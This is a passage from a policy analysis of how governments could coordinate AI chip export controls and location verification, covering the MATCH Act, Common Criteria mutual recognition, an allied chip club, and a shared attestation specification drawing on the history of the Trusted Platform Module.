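| South Korea | High-speed memory, some fabrication | Export licences for memory and finished chips |
| Netherlands | Machines that print chips | Export licences for machines, parts and technical help |
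| Japan | Other chipmaking equipment and materials | The same |
| European buyers | Large data-centre markets | Security rules for products on sale, and limits on the data a check sends abroad |
| Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Very large orders | Operating conditions for data centres, and access for inspectors |

The last column is an interpretation of fairly general powers, which these governments mostly use to decide whether goods may leave the country. In the European Union, national governments issue export licences, and EU law lets each control extra items for reasons of public security. Requiring checks for years after a sale would be a bigger step for an ally, though a licence can include conditions on later use.

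Taiwan could probably add the most. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, mentions an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Location checks on American designs would have missed these chips, because the designs were Huawei's own. A Taiwanese rule requiring TSMC to establish who was really behind an order would have had a better chance of catching them. The records kept under such a rule would also give treaty inspectors the production counts they would need.

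Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment is less directly connected to location checks on chips. Controls on this equipment limit how many chips China can make for itself, and therefore how many remain outside any American mandate.

### How American law reaches foreign goods

Two main rules can extend American law to a chip that never enters the United States, such as an accelerator made in Taiwan that its designer ships straight to Malaysia. The de minimis rule covers foreign goods with more than a certain share of controlled American content, usually 25%. The foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods made with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment is a product of that technology. The second rule nearly always covers advanced chips, so the Commerce Department can require a licence for the Malaysian sale and attach conditions to it.

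This is the quickest legal route because the Commerce Department can write the rule itself, without any foreign government's agreement. It is also the route allies resent most, as the dispute over the MATCH Act shows.

The Act concerns chipmaking equipment, not location checks, but it is the most developed American plan for making allies adopt matching controls. The April 2026 bill gave them 150 days, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. In June, Representative Michael Baumgartner offered a version in the U.S. House of Representatives as an amendment to the defence bill, with a longer deadline and a detailed procedure for judging how well partners had cooperated:

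1. From the day of enactment, American officials ask allied supplier countries to control key equipment going anywhere in China or another country of concern. Allies would also have to presume refusal for exports to the most important chip factories there, and require licences for servicing machines inside them.
2. Within 90 days, officials identify the equipment and factories, in consultation with allies.
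3. Within 120 days, they tell Congress which allies have not adopted the controls, what further incentives might persuade them and what the United States could do instead.
4. By day 240, they either certify that every ally has complied or give Congress a list of those that have not. The Commerce Secretary can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days, if allies are taking "concrete, verifiable steps".
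5. If they cannot certify full compliance, Commerce must apply American controls to equipment from the listed countries. It can claim jurisdiction over the machines or restrict the American components inside them.

The amendment's definitions make the last step very powerful because few modern machines would fall outside them. They replace the usual content threshold with anything above zero, and they also cover foreign goods containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology.

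An ally has some freedom in how to comply, because its controls need only have "the same practical effect" as the American ones. If it complies late, Commerce may lift the American controls, but must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its own. The section expires after five years. American officials alone decide whether an ally's controls are equivalent, and the amendment gives the ally no new way to contest their decision.

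The Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Stanciuc reports that China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. In June, Dutch ministers were in Washington about the MATCH Act for the second time in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The trade minister was due back this week. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the bill is too broad and may have to wait until next year.

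Supporters of the Act reasonably argue that if the United States restricts its own equipment makers and allies do not follow, China will buy similar machines from Japan or the Netherlands, and American companies will lose sales without denying China the equipment. The Dutch have shown that they will act under their own law. They never let ASML ship extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China, and in 2023 they limited exports of some older deep ultraviolet (DUV) models, after American lobbying but without a deadline in an American statute.

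ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter limits would only push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. He has an obvious commercial interest, but if he is right, verification would become harder. Foreign suppliers know roughly how many of their machines a Chinese factory has, and their engineers visit to service them. Outsiders would have much less information for estimating how many undeclared chips a factory full of Chinese tools could make.

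Congress could later copy the MATCH procedure for chip security, giving allies 240 days to require location checks on their own chips. That would probably produce rules quickly. It would also lead allied governments to see chip checks as something Washington imposes on them, which would make them poor advocates for the system in Beijing.

### Routes that need consent

States can instead pass parallel laws. In July 2025, for example, Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship American AI chips. In 2024 the United States created a licence exception for certain semiconductor and quantum items going to countries that had adopted equivalent controls, which rewards countries for matching its controls rather than penalizing those that don't. Parallel laws let each state follow its own procedures, but they diverge as governments change, and no state has to accept another's findings.

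A small-group agreement fixes some of this by setting out common duties and a way to settle disagreements. Perhaps six or seven governments would need to sign it. O'Keefe compares the first stage of such a group to COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated export controls during the Cold War. He expects members to want procedures that check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", which is roughly what the Dutch are asking for now. IO+ reports that Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, has likewise said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

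The Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's successor, maintains lists of sensitive goods that more than 40 states control, and it might be useful for agreeing on definitions. But a chip security regime might never get started if it had to begin there. Members decide by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, could block a new entry. Neither China nor Taiwan belongs. Wassenaar also coordinates which goods need a licence, and has no means of testing chips or checking them after export.

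### Accepting another state's certificate

Mutual recognition deals with a narrower problem, which is how one government can rely on another's tests without repeating them. The best working model is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, together with the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), under which governments accept each other's certificates. For a Korean AI chip, it could work like this:

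1. The participating governments agree on a protection profile, a document that lists the security requirements for one kind of product, in this case a chip with a location check.
2. The Korean designer sends its chip to a licensed laboratory, which tests it against the profile.
3. South Korea's certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate for that version of the chip.
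4. The US Commerce Department accepts the certificate as proof that the chip meets the American standard, without a second test.

Commerce would have little reason to do this unless it trusted the Korean body. The CCRA Management Committee's *Operating Procedures* (2004) address trust through "shadow certification", in which experts from other participants study a national scheme's documents, spend two weeks on site and review at least two of its evaluations. Governments can also take part without issuing certificates. Common Criteria India's *International Partners* distinguishes participants that produce certificates from those that only agree to recognise them.

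Even friendly governments limit which of each other's security certificates they accept automatically. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, the 2014 arrangement covers certificates based on a jointly developed profile. It generally covers other certificates only up to the second of the standard's seven assurance levels. A chip that has to withstand a state's own laboratories would need much deeper testing than that level provides.

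The arrangement also has an escape clause. An older text on the Common Criteria portal lets a participant decline a certificate on grounds of national law or official obligation, but only for the application in question. Rivals would probably use such a clause often, but it would still be useful because a refusal over one chip would not end the whole arrangement.

The larger difficulty is that a shadow team mainly assesses competence, and a skilled certification body could still ignore a hidden function on its government's orders. The certificate also covers a design, so it does not show that each chip leaving the factory matches the version tested in the laboratory. Beijing would almost certainly want its own laboratories to repeat important tests on American chips, and Washington would want the same for Chinese ones. The two sides would then save less work than allies do.

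Membership in the Common Criteria recognition arrangement does not closely follow military alliances. The Common Criteria portal lists India and Malaysia alongside Germany and Japan. China is not a member, but it publishes a national version of the standard, so its engineers already know its terms. A bloc can also keep its own scheme while staying in a wider one. For example, the Swedish certification body CSEC has procedures for running the recognition arrangement alongside the EU's separate certification scheme.

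The timings below are rough judgements, and assume that governments start with a reasonably clear idea of what they want.

| Route | Likely speed | Consent needed | Openness to a rival later |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rules on foreign-made goods | Months | None from allies | Low, because Washington writes and interprets the rules |
| Parallel national laws | One to three years | Each legislature or ministry | Moderate: a rival can copy the law, but others can ignore its results |
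| Small-group agreement | One to three years | The founders | Depends on the admission rule |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Slow, possibly never | Every member, including Russia | Moderate on paper, but China would need every member's consent |
| Mutual recognition | Several years | Each participant | Fairly high if a rival can repeat the tests |

States can combine these routes. A small group could agree on the duty, put it into parallel laws and use mutual recognition for the tests. This would be slower than an American order, but probably not by much if the United States then had to spend a year disputing the order with its allies.

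### Security guarantees for large orders

Governments that want a lot of chips may accept conditions that they would reject from a foreign legislature. On March 5, 2026, Alper and Nellis of Reuters described a draft American framework in which the conditions grew with the size of the order. Even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence, and could be exempt only if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that stopped them from being linked into larger clusters. A foreign company that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need its government to give Washington assurances. Installations of up to 200,000 could require visits from American export officials. For 200,000 or more, officials were considering whether to require foreign states to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

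The "or" in that last condition matters because, if a government could satisfy it by investing alone, the United States would gain a data centre but learn nothing more about where the exported chips were. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Reuters that the rule could help reduce diversion. But he thought its worldwide licence requirements were too broad and raised concerns that the administration wanted bargaining leverage over allies more than security.

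If the software for small orders reliably limited clustering, it would restrict large training runs. That is closer to what an AI treaty would need than anything in the Chip Security Act's first stage. But the limit would apply only to foreign buyers, who would have to trust that the software did nothing else.

The Commerce Department confirmed that it was debating new rules and said it would follow its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had promised to invest in the United States. According to the draft, Washington had already required Saudi Arabia to give government assurances before buying advanced chips. Such a promise between governments gives American officials someone to hold responsible, but it does not settle who runs the landmark servers or what happens when a check fails. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*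 (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said in June that the United States was also working closely with the Emirates on an "AI Acceleration Partnership".

Pax Silica, Helberg's main project, is a larger but looser group. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, counts 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 for a separate statement on AI. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands was among the founders, although both are needed for chip security.

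The initiative's stated subjects are minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure, which could accommodate a chip security agreement. But agreeing to build reliable supply chains is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to let another state verify one's chips, so the 25 signatories do not necessarily support tracking. The statement on AI might even hinder an agreement. It commits its signatories to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), and a cap on training runs would be hard to present as pro-growth.

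Officials also describe the group's purpose differently. At the launch, an official said it was "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY. Six months later, Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) described its aim as reducing global dependence on China. Both descriptions may be sincere, since a country can diversify its suppliers without wanting to isolate the largest one, but Beijing will presumably pay more attention to the second.

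### Would tracking cost the United States its allies' trust?

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), an American trade group, thinks a location verification mandate would drive partners away. Mike Flynn of ITI argued in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that Chinese companies would advertise their products as "tracking-free". Allies would then have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones they might consider more private. Flynn accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify location, but he objects to the government requiring it and would rather give the Bureau of Industry and Security more money and staff.

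CSIS makes a similar argument with historical examples. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted communications but gave the government access to the keys. Foreign companies responded by selling alternatives, with privacy as the selling point. More recently, Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from purchases of the American F-35 fighter, partly because they worried that Washington could control it through its software.

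These examples are weaker than they first seem. Clipper would have let officials read private messages, whereas a ping shows roughly where a chip is. The F-35 buyers also worried about rising costs and wanted more strategic autonomy in general, so it is hard to say how much the software mattered. Still, in both cases, foreign customers couldn't be sure what an American government might later do with a product. The Chip Security Act's soft wording on kill switches does not remove that worry.

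The sponsors reply that verification would let the United States sell more. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* cites the bill's text on greater flexibility in export controls, which could allow more partners to receive larger shipments with less paperwork. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, also argued that supplying allies with advanced computing would foster goodwill.

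The sponsors are right that a regulator who can detect diversion has less reason to refuse a sale in advance. But allies would accept the checks immediately, while the Secretary would still decide whether to loosen the rules. They have reason to be cautious, because the Biden administration exempted close allies from most chip restrictions, but the 2026 draft would have applied licence requirements worldwide.

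Nvidia's decision to require its Fleet Intelligence service for foreign neoclouds should provide some evidence of whether monitoring drives customers away. If ITI is right, those companies will move orders to suppliers that do not monitor them. If they keep buying from Nvidia, that will suggest that tracking matters less to them than performance and supply, although a U.S. government rule might still bother them more than a vendor's.

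CSIS recommends that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology review feasibility before any mandate, and that allies align their standards for voluntary verification. Allies would accept voluntary checks more easily, but smugglers would not take part in them. A mandate that allies administer jointly might address more of their objections. CSIS estimates that a global system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers, at a cost of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is very little compared with the price of the chips, so allied governments could easily afford to run the servers on their own territory and keep the raw results, which would let them see directly what the system collected.

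### An allied club with a way in

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, whose name recalls Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, would make allied control of the chip supply chain the basis for a lasting agreement. Members would regulate dangerous frontier AI at home and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer countries. They would also use export controls and similar tools to stop non-members from undercutting them. A central organisation would publish standards, which members would put into national law. The organisation would inspect members for compliance, and members would review one another. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to advanced chips.

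The club would be open to most states willing to accept the whole package. O'Keefe does not settle whether it should admit only democracies, but warns that if China builds an independent chip industry, the club would be "seriously weakened" without China as a member.

That warning points to a timing problem. While China badly needs foreign chips and machines, the club has a lot to offer it but little reason to let it in. Once China can make enough of its own, the club needs China to join but no longer has anything China needs. Founders could reduce the problem by publishing the entry terms at the start, when they are least tempted to write them around a particular applicant. They might still go back on those terms later, but they would have to do so publicly.

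The Cold War precedent for including a rival in export controls isn't encouraging. COCOM never admitted the Soviet Union, and its members wound it up in 1994, after the Soviet collapse. Russia, by then much less of a rival, helped to found COCOM's replacement, Wassenaar, where Russia's vote now makes new controls harder to agree. An AI chip club would need to decide in advance which decisions require unanimity, because allies will hesitate to admit China if one new member could stop every update.

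The wording of an admission rule can by itself determine whether a chip security club is open to rival states. *MRA of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates issued under a Fixed-time Certification Process*, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, covers a recognition agreement that admits only government bodies from the EU or the neighbouring EFTA states. China and the United States could not join, however competent their laboratories. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, by contrast, a would-be certifier must show that it can do the work. A chip security club that restricted membership by region would be a bloc from the start, even if its members had no hostile intentions.

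It matters just as much whether the founders submit to the checks themselves, and the Chip Security Act does not require this of American data centres. O'Keefe's club does better, since every member would regulate its own developers. But its members would also work together to keep outsiders from obtaining high-risk AI, so Beijing could see an invitation to join as an ultimatum. The two aims can be compatible. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also combines restrictions with benefits, and many states joined it, though the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and some other members still resent this.

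Commercial interests will push members both for and against admitting China. ASML loses money when the Dutch government keeps its machines out of China, so the Netherlands would have a lasting reason to support Chinese entry. Companies that grow under the restrictions by supplying allied buyers who might otherwise choose Chinese products would have a reason to oppose it. The longer the club lasts without China, the more such companies there are likely to be.

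Allies could test a rival's interest early without offering it membership. They could invite a Chinese laboratory to evaluate a chip already legal to sell in China against a draft protection profile, while an allied laboratory evaluated a Chinese chip against the same profile. Each side could send a team to observe the other's evaluation. If the trial went badly, each side would still have its own rules and would have lost little more than laboratory time.

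## Writing a specification that several vendors can implement

Nvidia's monitoring service checks the company's chips with its own certificates and reference values. If every chipmaker built its own version, a regulator would get results that it could not easily compare, and a rival would have to trust each company separately. A common specification would let any approved verifier check any approved chip. Laboratories in two countries would also need one to test each other's chips against the same requirements.

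Most of the parts already exist. The computer industry has also tried something similar with China, with mixed results, over the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip for ordinary PCs.

### What to fix and what to leave open

A specification has to define whatever two products must agree on to complete a check. Everything else is better left to vendors, since each extra requirement may exclude some vendors' designs.

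| Subject | What the text should fix | What vendors can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | Certificate format, and one permanent identity per chip | How the chip stores its secret key |
| Messages | Order, length and encoding of every field | Drivers and internal wiring |
| Freshness | Nonce length, and when the clock starts and stops for a timed reply | The circuit that produces signatures |
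| Firmware measurement | Which firmware the chip must measure, and in what order | What the firmware contains |
| Reports | Names and units for chip model, declared site, time and result | Dashboards and extra diagnostics |
| Failures | Separate codes for a failed check, an unreachable chip and an unsupported algorithm | Repair procedures |
| Conformance tests | Public test cases, including forged messages that a product must reject | Internal testing |

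Timed replies need particular care because slow hardware can distort the measured distance. At 100 km per millisecond, a chip that takes 5 ms to sign its answer looks up to 500 km farther away than it is. If the specification required a signed reply within 1 ms, vendors with slower signing circuits might fail. Cryptographers avoid this with distance bounding. The chip commits to some random bits in advance, quickly combines them with the challenge during the timed part, and signs the whole exchange afterwards, so signing speed doesn't affect the measured distance.

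The specification also needs to list the firmware to measure. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the firmware. One vendor might measure only the code that starts the chip, while another also measures the code that counts the chip's operations. Both chips could pass, but only the second result would help verify a limit on training runs.

TechNet, an American technology trade group that opposes the Chip Security Act as drafted, points out that many secure data centres limit their connections to outside networks by design. A single "no reply" failure code would therefore make a bank's isolated chip look the same as one that a smuggler had unplugged. The specification could let isolated sites use a local verifier and set a deadline for delivering its signed results.

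### One message between two vendors

Suppose vendor A, a Chinese company, has sold an accelerator to a data centre in Jakarta, and vendor B, an American company, has built the verifier. An identity and firmware check could work like this:

1. B's verifier lists the protocol versions, signature algorithms and hash algorithms it supports, and A's chip picks a combination that it supports too.
2. The chip sends its certificates. They lead back to A's root certificate, which B's verifier already has on its approved list.
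3. The verifier asks for the chip's measurements and includes a new 32-byte nonce.
4. The chip replies with numbered entries. Entry 1 might be the hash of its start-up code, entry 2 the hash of its main firmware and entry 3 its settings, including whether debugging is off. It then signs a hash of the request and reply together: signature = Sign(chip's key, H(request ‖ reply)), where ‖ means that one follows the other.
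5. The verifier checks the signature and compares each entry with the reference values for that chip model.
6. It issues a signed report giving the chip's identity, the time, the version of the specification and the result.

The signature covers both the request and the reply, so a computer relaying the messages cannot change the verifier's request without being detected. If the two products share no algorithm, the check ends at the first step, and the report should record an unsupported algorithm, not a suspected violation.

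B's engineers could write most of this software without talking to A. For the comparison, however, B needs A to publish reference values in a format B's software can read, and to do so promptly whenever the firmware changes.

Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, shows the industry's progress so far. Intel describes an option in which its client collects evidence from both a processor and an Nvidia accelerator. Intel checks the processor's evidence itself, but the accelerator's evidence goes to Nvidia's own service, so the customer can use a single system but gets no independent check of Nvidia's chip.

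### The existing pieces

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes internet protocols, has a remote attestation architecture that separates the jobs in a check. One party vouches for the chip, another supplies reference values, a third verifies the evidence and a fourth acts on the result. Nvidia does the first three in its own service. A joint regime could give them to different organisations without inventing a new architecture, though the IETF's does not define every message.

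The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), published by the industry standards group DMTF, defines the messages in the example up to the signed reply. Recent versions include Chinese cryptographic algorithms as options, and Nvidia's accelerators already use SPDM for their attestation evidence. Because SPDM was designed mainly for components inside a computer, a remote check also needs software to carry the messages across a network.

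DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, ties a chip's identity to its firmware. The chip starts with a secret that only its earliest code can read. At each stage of starting up, it derives a new secret:

next secret = KDF(current secret, H(next piece of firmware))

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way calculation that produces new keys. Changing one piece of firmware changes every later secret, so the altered firmware cannot sign with the old key. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), the consortium behind the TPM, maintains DICE.

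Caliptra goes further by providing circuit designs and firmware for a root of trust inside a larger chip. *Caliptra*, from the CHIPS Alliance, the open hardware group that hosts the code, lists its functions as identity, measured start-up and attestation for processors and AI accelerators in data centres. The group says a later release added protection against future quantum computers and a way to transfer ownership. OpenTitan, which Google started and the non-profit lowRISC manages, is a similar open design for a complete security chip that can stand alone or form part of a larger one.

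None of these pieces verifies location by itself. The IETF's attestation token has a field for coordinates, but the device itself reports them. Someone would still have to specify the timed exchange and the rules for landmark servers, probably in a fairly short addition to SPDM.

### What the vendors support

Nvidia and AMD are competitors, but both helped Google and Microsoft define Caliptra, a design for a chip's root of trust, according to the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reported, after conversations with engineers, that Microsoft and Google seemed certain to require a Caliptra-based root of trust in chips for their data centres. These two large buyers could therefore spread the design without any law. But a company's support for the project does not show that a particular accelerator contains the design, so a mandate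 would need a list of the chip models that do.

Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0* describes a different design for Kunpeng servers. The root of trust is in the server's management controller, which starts before the main processor, and a separate Chinese security module supplies the national cryptographic algorithms. If a check fails, the system can stop programs, disable processor cores or force a restart. The document doesn't cover Ascend, Huawei's line of AI accelerators, so it is only indirect evidence of what those chips could attest. Still, Huawei clearly has engineers who could implement an attestation standard.

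The Huawei design is another reason to limit the shared specification to reporting. A requirement to disable a failing chip would alarm foreign buyers of American hardware, while a ban on such functions might exclude Huawei's servers. Both companies could report the same measurements in the same format, and governments could debate enforcement separately.

Nvidia first announced its location software as an optional agent that customers would install themselves. It said the agent could read data from the chips but not change their settings, and that its GPUs (the chips it sells as AI accelerators) had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. According to TechInformed, the agent would send timed signals to servers that Nvidia runs, and the signals would show roughly which country a chip was in. Nvidia has since decided to require the service for foreign neoclouds.

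NVIDIA describes the finished service's integrity check in detail, but not its location estimate. A common specification would have to state whether the chip signs the timed exchange or the agent merely times its host computer's connection. If only the host takes part, the delay shows the host's location, not the chip's. The specification would also have to let other organisations run landmark servers, a small technical change that would matter a lot to a rival.

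### The Trusted Platform Module as a test case

The TPM is a small chip that records which software a computer loads and signs the record on request. Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, explain that the designers wanted it to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC. Before each program runs, the program before it sends the TPM a hash of the new code, and the TPM updates its record:

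new record = H(old record ‖ hash of the next program)

The final value therefore depends on every program and on their order. TCG, whose members are mostly technology companies, published the widely used version 1.2 in 2003. It relied on two algorithms, RSA for encryption and signatures and SHA-1 for hashing.

China set up a trusted computing group in 2006 and issued its own specification for a national module in December 2007, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The Trusted Cryptography Module did a similar job to the Trusted Platform Module using Chinese algorithms, but China published only part of its software interface. Osborn and Challener report that Dell and Lenovo put the Chinese module in computers they sold in China.

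TPM 2.0 made the algorithms interchangeable. TCG moved them to a separate table, so engineers could add one by giving it a number, without rewriting the specification. China had to publish its algorithms to get them into the table, and it published SM2 for signatures and encryption, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encrypting data. Russia had published its algorithms too, but its standards left out some critical parameters. This led to incompatible versions, which kept TCG from standardising the Russian algorithms.

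There is reasonable evidence that this brought the two systems closer together:

- China voted for TPM 2.0 when it became an international standard, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015).
- Huawei joined TCG's board the next year, as the Trusted Computing Group (2016) announced. Lenovo was already a member of the board.
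- TCG members in Greater China later proposed the basis for adding SM2 encryption to TPM 2.0, according to the Trusted Computing Group.
- China rewrote the interface of its own module in 2020. The National Cryptography Administration's *GM/T 0012-2020* (2020) refers to the international TPM standard for both its commands and its data structures.

The vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because Russia also voted yes. Osborn and Challener had reported that Russia banned TPMs, and they expected TCG to leave out Russia's algorithms. So a government could approve the standard without having its own algorithms included, and without necessarily wanting TPMs used at home. Germany, an American ally, did not vote to approve the standard.

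Access to the Chinese market changed much less. A few months after the vote, Li and Liu (2015), in *Introduction to the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China*, explained that products such as TPMs could be sold only if the Chinese regulator had certified them. Vendors could not get a certificate just by adding the published algorithms to a common chip in software. The regulator did all the testing itself, and selling or using foreign encryption products was illegal.

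China's Cryptography Law made certification voluntary for many commercial products from 2020. But when Microsoft released Windows 11 in October 2021, many Chinese users could not install it because their computers had no TPM. Ye reports in *How a banned encryption chip is stopping China from running Windows 11* that one user complained Dell had left the chip out to comply with Chinese policy.

More recent evidence is mixed. A draft Chinese standard for printers and other office devices would have required the national module, but the final text of September 2024 made it optional. SESEC reports that foreign suppliers had objected to the cost of replacing their TPMs. This was a concession, though the standard was only recommended. In July 2025 the responsible Chinese committee announced a revision of the national trusted computing standard for servers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National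 Standardisation Administration issued plan for the revision of recommended national standard*. China has therefore not abandoned its separate system.

Interchangeable algorithms probably helped Chinese engineers accept the international design. The Chinese government still would not rely on foreign-made modules, because it also cared about who made and certified them. Chinese companies can meet the international standard and even sell compliant modules abroad. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has certified a TPM 2.0 from the Chinese company Nations Technologies, according to its *NS350 v30 (TPM Firmware 30.30.9220.9488)* (2024).

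*The Rise of China in Technology Standards* (Breznitz and Murphree, 2013), a study for a US congressional commission based on more than 60 interviews, found that China's separate standards had generally failed in the market, often even within China. But they had worked well as bargaining tools, particularly for lowering the royalties that Chinese manufacturers paid. A separate Chinese standard for AI chips might therefore be an opening position rather than a refusal. However, security is harder to bargain over than royalties, so the analogy may be too hopeful.

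A sensible rule for AI chips would require each chip to support either the Chinese or the Western algorithms and every verifier to support both, so that any verifier could check any chip. The specification should also list algorithms in a separate table, so that states can retire weakened ones without reopening the rest. Modular hardware may also help. *Trusted Computing Applied in OpenPOWER Linux* (Yin and Tian, 2015) describes how the Chinese company Teamsun used a plug-in card with the national module to make a foreign server platform meet Chinese requirements. An accelerator with a replaceable security module could perhaps do the same, although a removable part would be easier to tamper with.

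### Where to write it

The venue determines who can vote on the specification and affects whether outsiders will regard it as neutral. The speeds below are rough judgements.

| Venue | Who decides | Openness to Chinese firms | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium | Its board or founding companies | Depends on the charter | One to three years |
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies | High, through China's national body | About a year for a finished text, three or more for a new one |
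| ITU | Governments, with companies taking part | High | Two to four years |
| NIST | A US government agency | They can comment but not vote | One to four years |

A consortium is usually the fastest way to write a shared specification. Caliptra's founders announced it in 2022, and it has already reached version 2.1. Anyone can contribute code and attend meetings, but the four founding companies settle major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). All four are American, though ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* lists Futurewei (Huawei's American research arm) and the Shanghai chip designer VeriSilicon among the core members of the wider CHIPS Alliance.

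Chinese companies' influence would depend on how many seats they held. With four members, three votes carry a decision. If one Chinese company joined, a decision would need four votes out of five, and the four founders could still outvote it. If two joined, a decision would need five votes out of six, so each side could block the other. That would be fairer, but much slower if the two sides often disagreed.

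China votes in ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, through its national organisation. Both bodies also have a fast route for texts that a consortium has already finished. TCG qualified to use it in 2008 and had its standard by May 2009. But the fast route leaves outsiders little time to change anything. DIN (2014), the German standards institute, wanted TCG to withdraw TPM 2.0, partly because the process did not allow proper consultation on such a complex revision. TCG also kept responsibility for maintaining the text after ISO adopted it, so a vote at ISO does not necessarily transfer control.

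Both sides have to be open about the standards they develop. In 2006 ISO members rejected WAPI, a Chinese standard for encrypting wireless networks. *China's Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2006) reports that some members that voted against it were concerned that China had developed it behind closed doors and released too little information. A Chinese official also blamed diplomatic relations with the United States. Both explanations could be partly true, and a chip security standard would face the same suspicions.

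The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, is an obvious place for governments to meet. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* records that Atlas Computing presented flexHEG, the proposed shared security processor, at an ITU workshop. The presentation did not start a standard. American companies tend to be wary of the ITU because governments have so much influence there. They may be less wary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which can run an open contest. Two Belgians designed the encryption standard that NIST adopted in 2001 after a four-year competition. But the US government makes the final decision, which would be a serious drawback for China.

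It is probably best to write the specification in a consortium that gives Chinese companies real votes, then take it to ISO/IEC once several working products implement it. NIST and its Chinese counterpart could run tests in parallel. Chinese participation is plausible, since Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin describe setting international AI standards as a Chinese aim in *Strategic technology competition revisited*. But American export controls could hinder this. In 2020 the Commerce Department had to issue a special rule so that American companies could share certain technology with Huawei in standards bodies.

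A standards body can also document a rival's methods without endorsing them. The IETF published instructions for using the Chinese algorithms in TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic, while stating that it did not recommend them. Engineers could then build compatible products without first agreeing on whether the algorithms were good.

### Standards before statutes?

TechNet wants experts to evaluate chip security mechanisms through a standards process before Congress requires any. It argues that location checks are largely untested at scale, that rushed security features could create new weaknesses, and that foreign governments may see remote checks as American surveillance. A standards process would let engineers and governments deal with these problems while the mechanisms were still easy to change. According to Transformer, industry groups including TechNet asked Congress in July 2025 for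 a feasibility and standardisation review before legislation.

The CAIS Action Fund replies that the industry's position is a catch-22, because trade associations want proof that the technology works at global scale before the Act takes effect, but nobody can produce that proof without deploying the technology globally. It adds that Nvidia itself has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

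The history of the TPM mostly supports the second view. Manufacturers had used version 1.2 widely for years before ISO adopted it in 2009, and what they learned helped shape version 2.0. By 2013, TCG had been working on that revision for about eight years, and ISO did not publish it until December 2015. If Congress had to wait that long, smugglers would face no checks for a decade. A location protocol is much smaller than the TPM specification, so it should take less time, but companies that dislike the mandate would have little reason to hurry.

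TechNet is right, however, that if a law fixes the leading vendor's current product as the requirement, later standards work may only copy it. The 2025 U.S. House of Representatives bill increases that risk by limiting itself to techniques feasible at enactment, because a standard finished six months later would not count.

Congress could require a basic interim check immediately and set a date, perhaps two years later, for a published specification to replace it. If the standards body missed the date, the interim check would remain in force. Companies would have a reason to finish the specification, because delay would leave them with a cruder rule. The interim check should run in software where possible, so that vendors can replace it on chips already in use.

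### How a specification can fail

A public specification may still be one that only one vendor can meet. The clearest sign is that the text refers to a service or file that a single company controls, such as Nvidia's attestation service. Another sign is that only one company's products have passed the tests a year after publication. The IETF requires at least two independent implementations that work together before a protocol reaches its highest status. A chip security standard could adopt this rule and require that one of the two come from outside the mandating state's alliance.

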